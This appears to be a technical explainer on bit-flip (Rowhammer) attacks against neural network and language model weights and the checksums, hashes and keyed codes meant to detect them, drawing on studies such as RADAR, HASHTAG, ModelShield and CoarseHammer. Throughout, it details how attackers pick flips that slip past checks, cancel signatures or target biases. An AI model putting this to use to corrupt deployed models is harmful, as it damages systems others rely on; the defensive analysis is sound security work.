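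Some server memory uses codes that treat all the bits from one chip as a single symbol. Such a code can correct any number of flips within one chip, so a whole chip can fail without loss of data. An attacker then has to spread the flips over several chips, but the guarantee is still limited by the code's minimum distance, which is counted in symbols instead of bits.

### Why one in 2ʳ fails for chosen flips

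Descriptions of checksums often state that an *r*-bit check misses an error with probability 2⁻ʳ. Irvin's derivation shows where this comes from. Let a codeword have *N* bits in total, *r* of them check bits. The remaining *N* − *r* bits can take any value, so there are 2ᴺ⁻ʳ valid codewords among 2ᴺ possible patterns. If corruption produces every pattern with equal probability, the chance of ending up at a valid but wrong codeword is

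$$\frac{2^{N-r}-1}{2^N} = 2^{-r} - 2^{-N} \approx 2^{-r}.$$

The chance that a 32-bit check misses corruption is about one in 4.3 billion, however large the model is. But the derivation assumes that corruption makes every bit random, so about half of them flip. That might happen when a memory module fails badly, but not when an attacker flips 13 bits.

For a CRC, the problem goes deeper, because a CRC is linear. If *c* is the CRC (calculated from a starting value of zero), *M* the data and *D* the pattern of flipped bits, then

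$$c(M \oplus D) = c(M) \oplus c(D),$$

where ⊕ stands for XOR. The CRC stays the same exactly when *c*(*D*) is zero, so whether a pattern goes undetected depends only on the pattern. It doesn't matter what the weights are. The undetected patterns are the multiples of the generator, and the generator is public, so anyone can list them by multiplication.

A small example uses an 8-bit CRC with the generator 100000111. Two neighbouring weights, 5 and 20, are stored as 00000101 and 00010100, and their CRC is 00101101. Shifting the generator seven places to the left gives the pattern 10000011 10000000, which flips both sign bits and the two lowest bits of the first weight. The weights become −122 and −108, but the CRC is still 00101101. The same four flips go undetected in any two neighbouring weights. Of the 65,535 possible patterns of flips in two weights, 255 leave the CRC unchanged. That is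 one in 257, almost exactly the one in 256 that the formula predicts, but someone who deliberately picks one of the 255 will always evade the check.

A longer CRC lets fewer bit-flip patterns go undetected, but those patterns are still easy to calculate. A layer of 2,359,296 weights protected by one CRC-32 has about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of three sign flips. If roughly one in 2³² goes undetected, an attacker has about 500 million sets to choose from. The CRC would not stop such an attacker, who would still have to find a set that does the intended damage and that the memory chips allow.

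The designers of WEP, the encryption system of early Wi-Fi networks, made this mistake. A WEP receiver accepted a packet if its CRC-32 matched after decryption. WEP encrypted each packet by XORing it with a secret stream of bits, so flipping a bit of the encrypted packet flipped the same bit of the decrypted packet. An attacker could therefore change the message and adjust its encrypted CRC to match without knowing the key. *Message Authentication in WEP*, which sets out the linearity formula above, describes CRCs as "useless against malicious errors". *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, by Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, traces WEP's security flaws to the misuse of cryptographic building blocks.

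Encryption can weaken a check even against accidental flips. Koopman and colleagues warn that with some types of encryption, one flipped bit in the stored data becomes many wrong bits after decryption. A code with a minimum distance of 4 is then no longer guaranteed to detect even a single flip in memory. So encrypting the weights together with a CRC is no substitute for a check designed to resist deliberate changes.

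### Hashes and keys

A cryptographic hash also misses some changes. SHA-256, a standard hash, has a 256-bit output, so about 2ᴺ⁻²⁵⁶ versions of an *N*-bit block share any given hash value. Undetected sets of flips therefore almost certainly exist in any large model, and the worst-case miss probability is still 1. But the only known way to find such a set is to try about 2²⁵⁶ altered blocks, which is far beyond any computer. The protection assumes that attackers have no faster method. This is unproven, although decades of failed attempts to break such hashes support it.

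The protection depends on the length of the hash. If a defender keeps only 32 bits of a SHA-256 hash to save space, an attacker with a copy of the model can try sets of flips on their own computer without the defender noticing. After about 4 billion attempts, they can expect to find a set that leaves those 32 bits unchanged, so the check will miss it. An attacker who supplies the model has an easier task, because they can prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash. This takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for full SHA-256 but only about 65,000 for a 32-bit hash.

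An ordinary hash also needs a reference that the attacker can't overwrite, but a keyed authentication code (a keyed signature of cryptographic strength) doesn't. Without the key, the attacker can't produce a signature for altered weights or test on their own computer whether the old one still matches. They have to guess on the running system, where each guess against an ideal *r*-bit code succeeds with probability 2⁻ʳ, even for flips they choose. A 16-bit keyed code therefore lets through one attempt in 65,536. An unkeyed 16-bit hash would give almost no protection, because a laptop can find a match in moments.

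Not every keyed check reaches this ideal. One inexpensive design is a CRC with a secret generator, chosen at random from the irreducible polynomials of degree *r* (the binary counterparts of prime numbers). A change goes undetected only if the secret generator divides it. A change to a block of *m* bits can have at most *m*/*r* different irreducible factors of degree *r*, and there are about 2ʳ/*r* such polynomials. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most about

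$$\frac{m/r}{2^r/r} = \frac{m}{2^r}.$$

This guarantee holds even when an attacker chooses which bits to flip, but it weakens as the block gets longer. For a layer of 2,359,296 eight-bit weights, the block length *m* is about 19 million bits, and a 32-bit check guarantees only that the best-chosen change has at most a 1 in 228 chance of passing. With a 64-bit check, the limit is about one in a trillion. The check value must also stay secret, because an attacker who can read both it and the weights could work out which generators are possible.

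*Cryptographically Secure CRC for Lightweight Message Authentication* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) builds the generator by multiplying several smaller irreducible polynomials. These are easier to compute, but using them makes it more likely that two different messages share the same check value.

Keeping the layout of a check secret gives weaker protection still. Suppose the defender in the earlier example of 512 weights keeps secret which weights belong to each of the 16 groups of 32. An attacker flips two sign bits in opposite directions. The second weight is in the same group as the first with probability 31/511, so about one attack in 16 goes undetected. Even if the signatures are 16 bits long, the secret layout protects against this attack no better than a 4-bit keyed code. The layout also stays the same every time, so an attacker who can see which attempts cause an alarm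 gradually learns the groups.

The proof for *SANAI*'s secret layout bounds the expected number of flips in the worst-hit codeword, but only if the attacker chooses the flips without knowing the layout. Rahaman and colleagues found in tests that an attacker with the key could overwhelm codewords again, and they don't claim that their key-based protection is a cryptographic guarantee.

### What even the strongest guarantee assumes

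A full-length keyed code comes close to ruling out undetected changes, provided that the following conditions hold:

- The reference belongs to the right model. The defender calculated it from intact weights, and nobody has since replaced both the weights and the reference with an older matching pair.
- The key is still secret.
- The checking code is intact. If an attacker can alter the instruction that compares the two signatures, the check may accept any weights at all. The alarm also has to reach something that stops the model or reloads it.
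- The check reads every byte that affects the output. These include biases, normalization weights, the step sizes of quantized layers and the program that runs the model.
- The model computes with the same bytes that the check has read.

Any CRC, however strong, can miss a single bit flip if the flip changes the data used to locate the CRC. Koopman and colleagues describe network messages that state their own length. If a flip changes the stated length, the receiver looks for the CRC in the wrong place and may compare the data with bits that were never a CRC. A model file has similar entries, such as the size of each layer and the location of the file's signature, and they need protection before the checker relies on them.

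Hardware can make some of these conditions easier to meet. Rahaman and colleagues place their checker and its secret seed inside a part of the chip that they assume the attacker can't reach. This leaves a much smaller area to protect than main memory, where Rowhammer works, but the mathematics of the code can't confirm that the area is out of reach.

### The gap between check and use

The last condition in the list is the hardest to meet without excessive overhead. If a program verifies all the weights before running the model, a flip that occurs after the check but before the model uses the affected weight can change the answer without raising an alarm. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A stronger hash doesn't help, because the weights were intact when the program checked them.

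Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *ModelShield* (2021), check the weights after running the model instead of before. Their software calculates a hash of each layer in advance and stores it with the weights. After each run, it recalculates the hashes and sends the answer to the user only if they match the stored ones. If they differ, it can reload the correct weights. A flip that affected the answer will normally still be in memory when the check runs. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to undo the flip between the end of the computation and the check. Guo and colleagues consider this impossible with Rowhammer, because each memory cell flips in only one direction.

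Checking after every answer is expensive. They measured the time for one image on a graphics card, using SHA-256 and xxHash, a much faster hash with no cryptographic guarantee:

| Model | Running the model | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash with hash tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms | 12.52 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms | 22.12 ms | 0.37 ms |

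Guo and colleagues summarize the slowdown from straightforward hashing as up to 7 times, but in their VGG-11 timings the SHA-256 check alone takes 7.8 times as long as running the model. Hashing is slow here because each step depends on the result of the one before, so most of the graphics card sits idle.

The hash tree solves this problem. It splits a layer of *n* blocks into *c* chunks, hashes all the chunks at the same time, and then hashes the results together. The number of steps that have to follow one another is

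$$\left(\frac{n}{c}-1\right) + (c-1),$$

which is smallest when *c* is the square root of *n*. For example, the largest VGG-11 layer contains 36,864 blocks of 64 bytes. Hashing them in sequence takes 36,863 steps, but with 192 chunks it takes only 382. With xxHash and the tree, the extra time falls below 2% for all three models. (For MobileNetV2 the paper prints 0.10%, but the times in the table give about 1%.)

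Much of this speed comes from giving up the cryptographic guarantee. Guo and colleagues argue that they don't need it because all the vulnerable cells in a memory row flip in the same direction, so a Rowhammer attacker can't set bits freely. Changing a stored hash to a particular new value would need flips in both directions, and they put the chance of success for SHA-256 at one in 2¹²⁷. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the behaviour of memory chips, and it is weaker for a 64-bit hash. About 32 of the 64 stored bits can't flip in the available direction, so they must already match the new hash, which happens by chance about once in 2³² attempts. An attacker with a copy of the model could make that many attempts in advance, but would still need about 16 particular cells to flip, which is unlikely on a real chip.

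An attacker could also leave the stored hash alone and look for altered weights that produce the same hash, which non-cryptographic hashes aren't designed to prevent. The experiments don't test either approach. They run the standard bit-flip attack, which doesn't take the hash into account, ten times on each model.

Operators who want a full cryptographic hash can spend less time on it by checking less often. Running the SHA-256 check once for every 100 answers from VGG-11 adds about 8% to the total time, compared with 781% when it runs after every answer, but up to 100 altered answers may go out before the alarm. Operators can also check only part of the model each time. If the software checks a randomly chosen tenth of the layers after each answer, a flip in one layer affects nine released answers on average before the check finds it. That may be tolerable when the attacker wants to ruin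 the model's accuracy over weeks, but an attacker who needs a single wrong answer succeeds nine times out of ten. Hashing only a fixed selection of layers, as *HASHTAG* does, also saves time but never detects flips in the other layers.

Checking the weights as the chip loads them narrows the gap without a separate pass through memory. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that their detection circuit adds 0.41% to the area of a small AI chip and causes no delay. A check at this point covers any flip that happened in main memory, but not one that happens in the chip's own buffers after loading. ModelShield will also miss a flip in the buffers if the altered copy is gone before ModelShield hashes the weights.

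## What random and searched flips do to a model

Most bit flips do no visible harm, so tests with random flips tend to look reassuring. But random flips occasionally wreck a model, and they do far more damage when confined to a well-chosen part of it.

### Thirteen flips against a hundred

Later work followed the pattern of a 2019 experiment by Rakin and colleagues. Their best-known target was ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1%. The 8-bit version started at 69.5% accuracy (the abstract's 69.8% is the figure before quantization). They attacked it five times, using a different random sample of images each time, and the median attack needed 13 flips to push accuracy below 0.2%. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

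Larger networks were no safer. Eleven flips were enough for ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many weight bits. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference. The number of flips did depend on the images available to the search. Five attacks on the smaller ResNet-32 took 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips.

The random flips are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. If 10,000 of the 93.5 million bits could each ruin the model alone, a hundred random flips would have only about a 1% chance of hitting any of them. The model could therefore survive the random flips and still contain thousands of dangerous bits, of which an attacker needs to find only a few.

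### Why gradients reveal influential bits

For each weight $w$, the gradient $\partial L/\partial w$ measures how fast the loss $L$, the model's error, grows as that weight increases. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all its weights and takes roughly as much compute as a few ordinary runs. An attacker can raise the loss using the same gradients that training uses to lower it.

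Flipping bit $i$ moves a quantized weight by $2^i$ steps of size $\Delta w$, so the loss changes by roughly

$$|\Delta L| \approx 2^i \,\Delta w \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| .$$

With a step size of 0.01 and a slope of 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes the loss by about 0.005, and flipping the top bit changes it by about 0.64. Searched flips therefore tend to fall on high-order bits of weights with steep slopes. Direction also matters because a stored 0 can only become a 1, and for many bits the only possible flip would lower the loss.

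The formula is a linear approximation around the current weight, so it may be far off for a sign-bit flip, which changes the weight by half its range. Rakin and colleagues assumed an attacker who had all the weights and a small sample of images. The attacker didn't need the correct labels and used the intact model's answers instead.

The damage also depends on a weight's position in the network, because later layers process any error that an earlier layer introduces. In VGG16, another image classifier, 20 searched flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. The same number of flips in the last layer left accuracy at 85%.

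Some attacks need no gradients. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* describes one that uses only the stored weights to choose which sign bits to flip, without running the model. It targets floating-point weights, where a sign flip can't make a small weight large, but two flips still removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy. Ten flips, chosen by the attack or by a variant that runs the model once, removed more than 60% of the accuracy of 43 out of 48 image classifiers. In many of the same classifiers, up to 100,000 random sign flips had no consistent effect.

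The same study attacked Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Two sign flips, each in a different expert, cut its score on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0% and made it repeat one sentence over and over. The damage probably spreads because the model's attention mechanism carries the corrupted values to later tokens. After 27 random sign flips in its first five blocks of layers, the model still scored 70%, or 35 correct answers instead of 39. On a test this small, that drop could be chance.

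More flips don't always do more damage. Changing the signs of two weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ in one image filter changes the filter's output by $-2(w_i x_i + w_j x_j)$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the inputs they multiply. If the two terms have opposite signs, the second flip partly undoes the first.

### Rare failures among random flips

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, ran enough random trials to see what happens in the unlucky ones. In each trial, they flipped every bit of the 8-bit weights in the main layers of OPT-125M, a small language model, with probability 0.0003, or about 200,000 flips in total. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The intact model had a perplexity of 25, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 25 equally likely tokens. They counted any perplexity above 100 as a catastrophic failure.

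Most of the 500 trials stayed close to normal, but 26 failed, and the worst reached a perplexity of 6,442. The measured failure rate is 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 7.5%. They repeated the test on four other models, with 1,000 trials each:

| Model | Average flips per trial | Failed trials out of 1,000 | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 | 226 |
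| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | about 32,500 |

The last two models are about the same size and received almost the same number of flips, yet one failed 34 times as often as the other. A random-flip test on one model is therefore a poor predictor of how often another will fail.

Small tests will usually miss failures this rare. The chance of seeing none at all is:

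| Trials | True failure rate 5.2% | True failure rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 99% |
| 50 | 7% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 37% |

The choice of summary statistic can also hide the failures. The median stays the same even if nearly half of the trials end in collapse, while a single result of 6,442 among 20 trials would raise the mean from about 25 to about 346.

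Liu and Chen replayed individual flips from some of the failed trials to find out what had gone wrong, and found that some could wreck a model on their own. In OPT-125M, one top-bit flip raised the perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. Single flips raised it from 5 to about 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6 to about 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B.

These bits belong to weights that multiply unusually large activations. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta w$ and the weight multiplies an activation $x$, the output changes by $x\,\Delta w$. In the OPT-125M layer examined, one activation reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same flip changes the output at least about 30 times as much there as it would at most neighbours. All three verified single bits act on activations in the top 0.3% of their layer by peak size.

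A rough calculation suggests that there are about 178 such bits among roughly 680 million. If each of $K$ bits is fatal alone and flips with probability 0.0003, a trial fails with probability $1-(1-0.0003)^K$, which equals 0.052 when $K$ is about 178. The true number could be lower, since some failures may need several flips together. With 178 fatal bits, a test of 100 random flips would hit one only about once in 38,000 attempts. By contrast, a gradient search needed only 2 to 18 flips to push the perplexity above 100 on the eight unprotected models that Liu and Chen attacked this way.

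The defence spreads each large activation over many others before the layer multiplies them by its weights, and adjusts the weights so that the layer's output stays almost the same. Spreading a value $x$ evenly over 512 positions leaves $x/\sqrt{512}$, or about 4% of it, in each, so no single weight multiplies the full value. With this defence, the search needed 79 flips on OPT-125M and 99 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 100 flips weren't enough on the other six models.

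With the defence in place, none of the 1,000 random trials failed on any of the four models in the first table. Liu and Chen warn against reading this as zero risk, and by the 3/$n$ rule the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The improvement is clear for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed 34 times without the defence. For the two Llama models, a drop from one failure to none is weak evidence by itself. Their worst perplexities are better evidence, because they fell from 153 to 12 and from 934 to 6.

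Liu and Chen allowed flips only in the 8-bit weights of the main layers. They excluded normalization weights and the scale factors that convert stored integers into weights, and they don't claim to protect either.

### Random flips in a smaller set

Abumandour and colleagues designed their attack, CoarseHammer, to target the numbers that quantization leaves at high precision. They tested five image classifiers, a network that recognizes spoken words, and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In each run they flipped random bits one after another and measured the accuracy. In one series of runs they chose from all parameter bits, and in the other only from the bits of the high-precision numbers. Every bit they chose in this first experiment flipped.

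| Models | Random flips in all parameter bits (up to 64) | Random flips in high-precision numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Five image classifiers | median accuracy almost unchanged | reduced to chance in at least 89.8% of runs, within 32 flips |
| Speech network | reduced to chance in 33.4% of runs | reduced to chance in at least 89.8% of runs, within 32 flips |
| Four language models | reduced to chance in at most 12.5% of runs | reduced to chance in at least 81.5% of runs, within 64 flips |

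"Chance" means the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, such as 25% on a test with four options. For every model, the median successful run took at most 24 flips. The researchers didn't search for individual bits in either series, so the difference comes entirely from the set they drew the flips from.

A bit flip can change a bias far more than a weight because an 8-bit network stores its biases in 32 bits. The network multiplies weights by activations, adds up the products in a 32-bit register, and then adds the bias. A flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, while a flip in bit $k$ of a bias changes it by $2^k$ steps, which can mean hundreds of millions, although each step is smaller. Because the network adds the bias to every output of its channel, on every input, a high-order flip pushes the whole channel to the end of its permitted range and keeps it there. Clipping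 extreme values doesn't help, because the end of the range is itself the wrong value.

In ResNet-18, a random flip in a high-precision number lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one in an 8-bit weight did not lower it. Random flips across all bits did more damage to the speech network because 9.7% of its bits are in high-precision numbers, so about six of every 64 flips land there.

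The language models' failures are harder to explain. Their 8-bit weights hold over 99.96% of all parameter bits, so 64 random flips reach the high-precision numbers in at most 2.5% of runs. Yet up to 12.5% of runs ended with chance-level performance, so most of the failures in the worst-hit model must have started in the quantized part. One possible cause is the scale factors, which language-model formats often store for each small block of weights, but Abumandour and colleagues don't examine this. They also define failure differently from Liu and Chen. Even so, 64 random flips in their study caused failures more often than 15 million did in Liu and Chen's, likely because the studies differed in which bits could be flipped.

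The damage from random flips thus depends heavily on which bits are eligible:

| Bits eligible to flip | Model | Random flips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bits of floating-point weights | ResNet-18 | 1 | stops working |
| Top exponent bits of floating-point weights | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | accuracy falls to 6% |
| All bits of 8-bit weights | ResNet-18 | 100 | loses less than one point |
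| All bits of 8-bit weights in the main layers | Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | fails in 1 of 1,000 trials |
| High-precision numbers in a quantized model | ten models | up to 32 or 64 | at chance in at least 81.5% of runs |

### An attack that can take any bit in the set

Real memory makes this kind of attack easier than one that needs particular bits. Suppose an attacker has tested $m$ pages of memory for susceptible cells, and each cell is susceptible with probability $p$. The chance of finding a page that can flip one particular bit is about $mp$. If the target numbers contain $L$ bits spread over $C$ pages and any of them will do, the chance of at least one flip is

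$$1-(1-p)^{mL/C}.$$

Abumandour and colleagues calculated the chance that an attacker could flip the bits they need, assuming 1 GiB of tested memory with only 0.01 susceptible bits per million. The chance is 0.26% for one particular bit and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ for an attack that needs 28 particular bits. The chance of hitting at least one target bit is 94.8% or higher on all six smaller networks. Real memory usually has more susceptible bits than this example. An earlier study of 40 memory modules found between 0.11 and 2,065 flips per million bits, with a median of 33.

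The number of successful flips is a poor measure of damage here. DeepHammer, an earlier attack, searches only among bits that the memory can flip. In simulations of the two least susceptible kinds of memory, it made more successful flips than CoarseHammer on every network but reduced accuracy to chance less often. By a milder standard, a 10% relative loss of accuracy, DeepHammer did better in 4 of 24 comparisons.

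They also carried out the attack on a real desktop computer whose memory had built-in Rowhammer protection. The attacking program ran on the same machine, without special privileges or access to the model file. The results below are for nine of the ten models, attacked using 16 memory pages with susceptible cells.

| Model | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Chance | Average flips in target numbers |
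|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN (speech) | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25% | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25% | 66.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% | 67.0 |

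Only ResNet50's accuracy stayed clearly above chance, and it was still too low for most purposes. Stray flips crashed the victim program in fewer than 3% of runs on the image and speech networks, and never with the language models. But the damage is easy to notice. After a simulated version of the attack, a comparison with a smaller model flagged nearly every input.

The demonstration covers one desktop processor and one way of loading models. The attack can't reach an accelerator that keeps the high-precision numbers in its own on-chip memory. The median also leaves out the attacker's least successful attempts. With 4 memory pages instead of 16, attempts on the two smallest networks flipped a bit in the target numbers less than half the time.

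Changing the weights gives little protection, because the attack never reads them. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six smaller networks for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Training altered up to 40% of the 8-bit weights, which would make a list of bits found by an earlier search out of date. On four networks, every run still ended at chance accuracy. ResNet18 and ResNet50 recovered some accuracy between flips, and 92% of ResNet18 runs and 44% of ResNet50 runs reached chance. Storing the weights in fewer bits didn't help, as the attack succeeded in 96% of runs on Llama-3.2-3B with both 6-bit and 4-bit weights.

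### Where searched flips cluster

Most published attacks search for particular bits, and they tend to flip the top bit of a weight. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) ran 3,700 attacks on 8-bit image classifiers with three known methods and recorded 158,310 altered weights. The top bit had flipped in 80.4% of them, whereas a single random flip would hit it 12.5% of the time. In 4-bit models the share was 71.4%, compared with 25% for random flips. Most attacks changed only one or two bits per weight.

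A defender can exploit this cluster, but the resulting detection rate then depends on attackers continuing to behave the same way. Take a simple check that notices every change to a top bit and reads nothing else:

| Flips | Share of altered numbers that the check notices |
|---|---|
| Single random flips in 8-bit weights | 12.5% |
| The searched flips in *DeepNcode* | 80.4% |
| Searched flips that avoid the top bit | 0% |
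| Flips in biases or normalization weights | 0% |

If detection were counted per attack, the second row would be close to 100% for attacks that alter ten weights independently, but the third row shows that this helps little against an informed attacker. Flipping the second-highest bit moves a weight by 64 steps instead of 128, so the gradient formula suggests that avoiding the top bit would roughly double the number of flips needed. CoarseHammer belongs in the last row, and its designers point out that several published checks concentrate on the bits or layers that gradient searches tend to select.

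Velčický and colleagues use the cluster to design a code that replaces the usual bit patterns with longer ones. It assigns the patterns that differ in the most bits to values that originally differed only in the top bit. In their 7-bit code for 4-bit weights, changing 0 to −8 takes seven flips instead of one. With the three known attack methods, a successful attack on 4-bit models took 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips as before.

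An informed attacker can change 0 to −7 in the same code with only three flips and do nearly as much damage. For every other value, three flips are also enough to reach a neighbour of its usual target. The code's minimum distance guarantees only that altering a weight takes at least three flips, less than half the number the measured factor suggests.

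## Detection experiments on checks of stored weights

Several research groups have designed checks for model weights and tested them with bit flips found by a search. Each group chose and ran the attacks on its own check. Most were published attacks that take no account of the check, and only some groups also tested an attacker who knew about it.

### Two checks with the same average

RADAR dates from 2021 and later checks offer stronger guarantees, but its signature is simple enough to calculate which flips it misses. Li and colleagues divide the weights of a layer into groups, add up each group to get a sum $M$, and store two bits:

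$$S = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 4 .$$

The formula cuts the number line into bands 128 wide and numbers them 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on. The signature is the number of the band that contains the sum. For example, the weights 5, −20 and 31 add up to 16, which lies in band 0. Flipping the top bit of 5 changes the sum to −112, which lies in band 3, so the check raises an alarm. Flipping the second-highest bit instead turns 5 into 69 and the sum into 80, which is still in band 0, so the check misses the flip.

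Li and colleagues don't give a detection rate for each bit position, but it follows from the formula. A single top-bit flip moves the sum by 128, exactly one band, so the check always catches it. A flip of a lower bit $j$ moves the sum by only $2^j$, and the sum enters another band only if it was already close to the edge. If the sum is equally likely to lie anywhere in its band, this happens with probability $2^j/128$. The check then catches half of the flips in the second-highest bit and one in 128 in the lowest. For a single flip drawn evenly from all eight bits, the detection rate is

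$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1+\sum_{j=0}^{6}\frac{2^j}{128}\right)=\frac{1}{8}\left(1+\frac{127}{128}\right)\approx 24.9\% .$$

The check detects two top-bit flips that move the sum in the same direction, because together they shift it by two bands. It misses two flips that move the sum in opposite directions, because they cancel out. It also misses four flips in the same direction, since the band numbers repeat every four bands.

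The secondary hardware checker in *SANAI* uses a similar signature. The checker adds some of the 16 weights in a block and subtracts the others, following a secret pattern. The resulting sum falls in a band 64 wide, and the checker records only whether that band's number is odd or even. To measure its detection rate, Rahaman and colleagues flipped one bit in each of 8,774 blocks and repeated this for every bit position.

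| Flipped bit | RADAR's signature (calculated) | *SANAI*'s secondary checker (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| top (sign) | 100% | 0% |
| second | 50% | 100% |
| third | 25% | 50.4% |
| fourth | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| fifth | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| sixth | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| seventh | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| lowest | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Average | 24.9% | 24.4% |

The two checks would score almost the same in a test with single random flips, but the first catches every sign flip and the second catches none. A sign flip moves the sum by 128, which is exactly two bands in the second checker, so an odd band number stays odd no matter how many sign bits flip. When Li and colleagues ran 100 attacks on ResNet-18, each using ten flips chosen by search, 913 of the 1,000 flips were in the sign bit, and the second checker would have missed all of those. Rahaman and colleagues doubled the width of its bands, which made sign flips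 detectable but cut detection in the next two bits to 52% and 24%.

### Attacks that ignore the check

RADAR's results vary a great deal with the way the flips were selected:

| Flips | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten searched flips | ResNet-18 | catches 9.6 of 10 flips on average |
| Ten random top-bit flips, groups of 32 | layer of 512 weights | no alarm in about 1 round in 100,000 |
| Ten random top-bit flips, groups of 16 | layer of 512 weights | no alarm in about 1 round in a million |
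| Ten searched flips and ten meant to cancel them, neighbouring weights grouped | ResNet-20 | share of detected flips falls sharply |
| The same, with a secret layout | ResNet-20 | about as many detected as without the cancelling flips |

Most of the misses in the first row probably came from flips outside the top bit. In the 100 attacks on ResNet-18, 87 flips were in lower bits. If all 87 were in the second-highest bit, the check would miss about half of them, or 44. The exact detection rate was 96.1%, which implies 39 misses.

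On ResNet-20, the check caught only about seven flips in ten with groups of 64 neighbouring weights. All 1,000 flips found by the attack's search were in the top bit, so the misses came from flips that cancelled within a group. Li and colleagues improved detection by interleaving, which builds each group from weights spread across the layer. Flips that the attack places close together then usually end up in different groups.

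The rows with random flips show results for whole rounds. A round escapes detection only if, in every affected group, the changes cancel or add up to a multiple of four bands. For ten random top-bit flips, this probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with groups of 32 and about 6 × 10⁻⁷ with groups of 16, so the measured rates are roughly those expected by chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the risk is even smaller in a full-size network, which may be true for random flips.

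Setting suspicious groups of weights to zero restores most of the lost accuracy. Ten flips reduced ResNet-18 from 69.8% accuracy to 0.18%, and the repair brought it back to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract reports a recovery to above 69%, higher than any result in its table. The model therefore loses some accuracy even when the attack is detected, unless the operator reloads the original weights.

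Li and colleagues accepted such a weak signature because it needs little storage and adds little running time. For ResNet-18 with groups of 512, the signatures take up 5.6 KB and add 0.06 seconds to a simulated run of 3.3 seconds. A 13-bit CRC for the same groups would always detect two flips in a group, but it takes up 36.4 KB and adds 0.32 seconds.

*HASHTAG* saves time differently, by computing a stronger signature for only a few layers. It uses the Pearson hash, which processes the weights one at a time and keeps a running value $h$ between 0 and 255. Each weight $x$ changes $h$ to $T(h \oplus x)$, where $T$ is a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The final value of $h$ is the layer's signature.

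A version with 2-bit weights shows how changes can cancel. Suppose the table turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the running value starts at 0.

| Weights | Running values | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (intact) | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Changing a single weight always changes the signature, because the table never gives two inputs the same output, so the difference in the running value persists to the end. A second changed weight can remove the difference, as in the last row, but only if it takes one particular value of the 256 possible with 8 bits. If an attacker alters two or more weights without regard to the hash, the signature stays the same about once in 256 attempts, or 0.4%. Simulations with random changes to 1,000 values gave the same rate.

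For an attack that alters several weights in each of $l$ hashed layers, the chance that all the signatures stay the same is $(1/256)^l$. *HASHTAG* calls this a worst-case bound, and it holds for any number of altered weights. But the derivation assumes that the attacker doesn't know the secret order in which the hash reads the weights, and so doesn't try to preserve the signatures. The bound therefore covers only accidental matches, and doesn't apply if the attacker has found out the order.

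In the experiments, the standard search attacked each model 50 times and continued until the model was guessing.

| Model | Average flips per attack | Layers in the model | Hashed layers needed to detect all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 90 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet20 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| ResNet18 | 8 | 21 | 2 |
| ResNet34 | 9 | 37 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 53 | 5 |

The last column gives the smallest number of layers that produced a detection rate of 100%, so the rate for new attacks could well be lower. For MobileNetV2, hashing three layers instead of five gave a detection rate of 96.2%. Even detecting all of 50 independent attacks would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8%. The test also favours the check because of how the layers are chosen. The method scores each weight by its size and gradient, and the attack uses gradients too, so both tend to pick the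 same layers.

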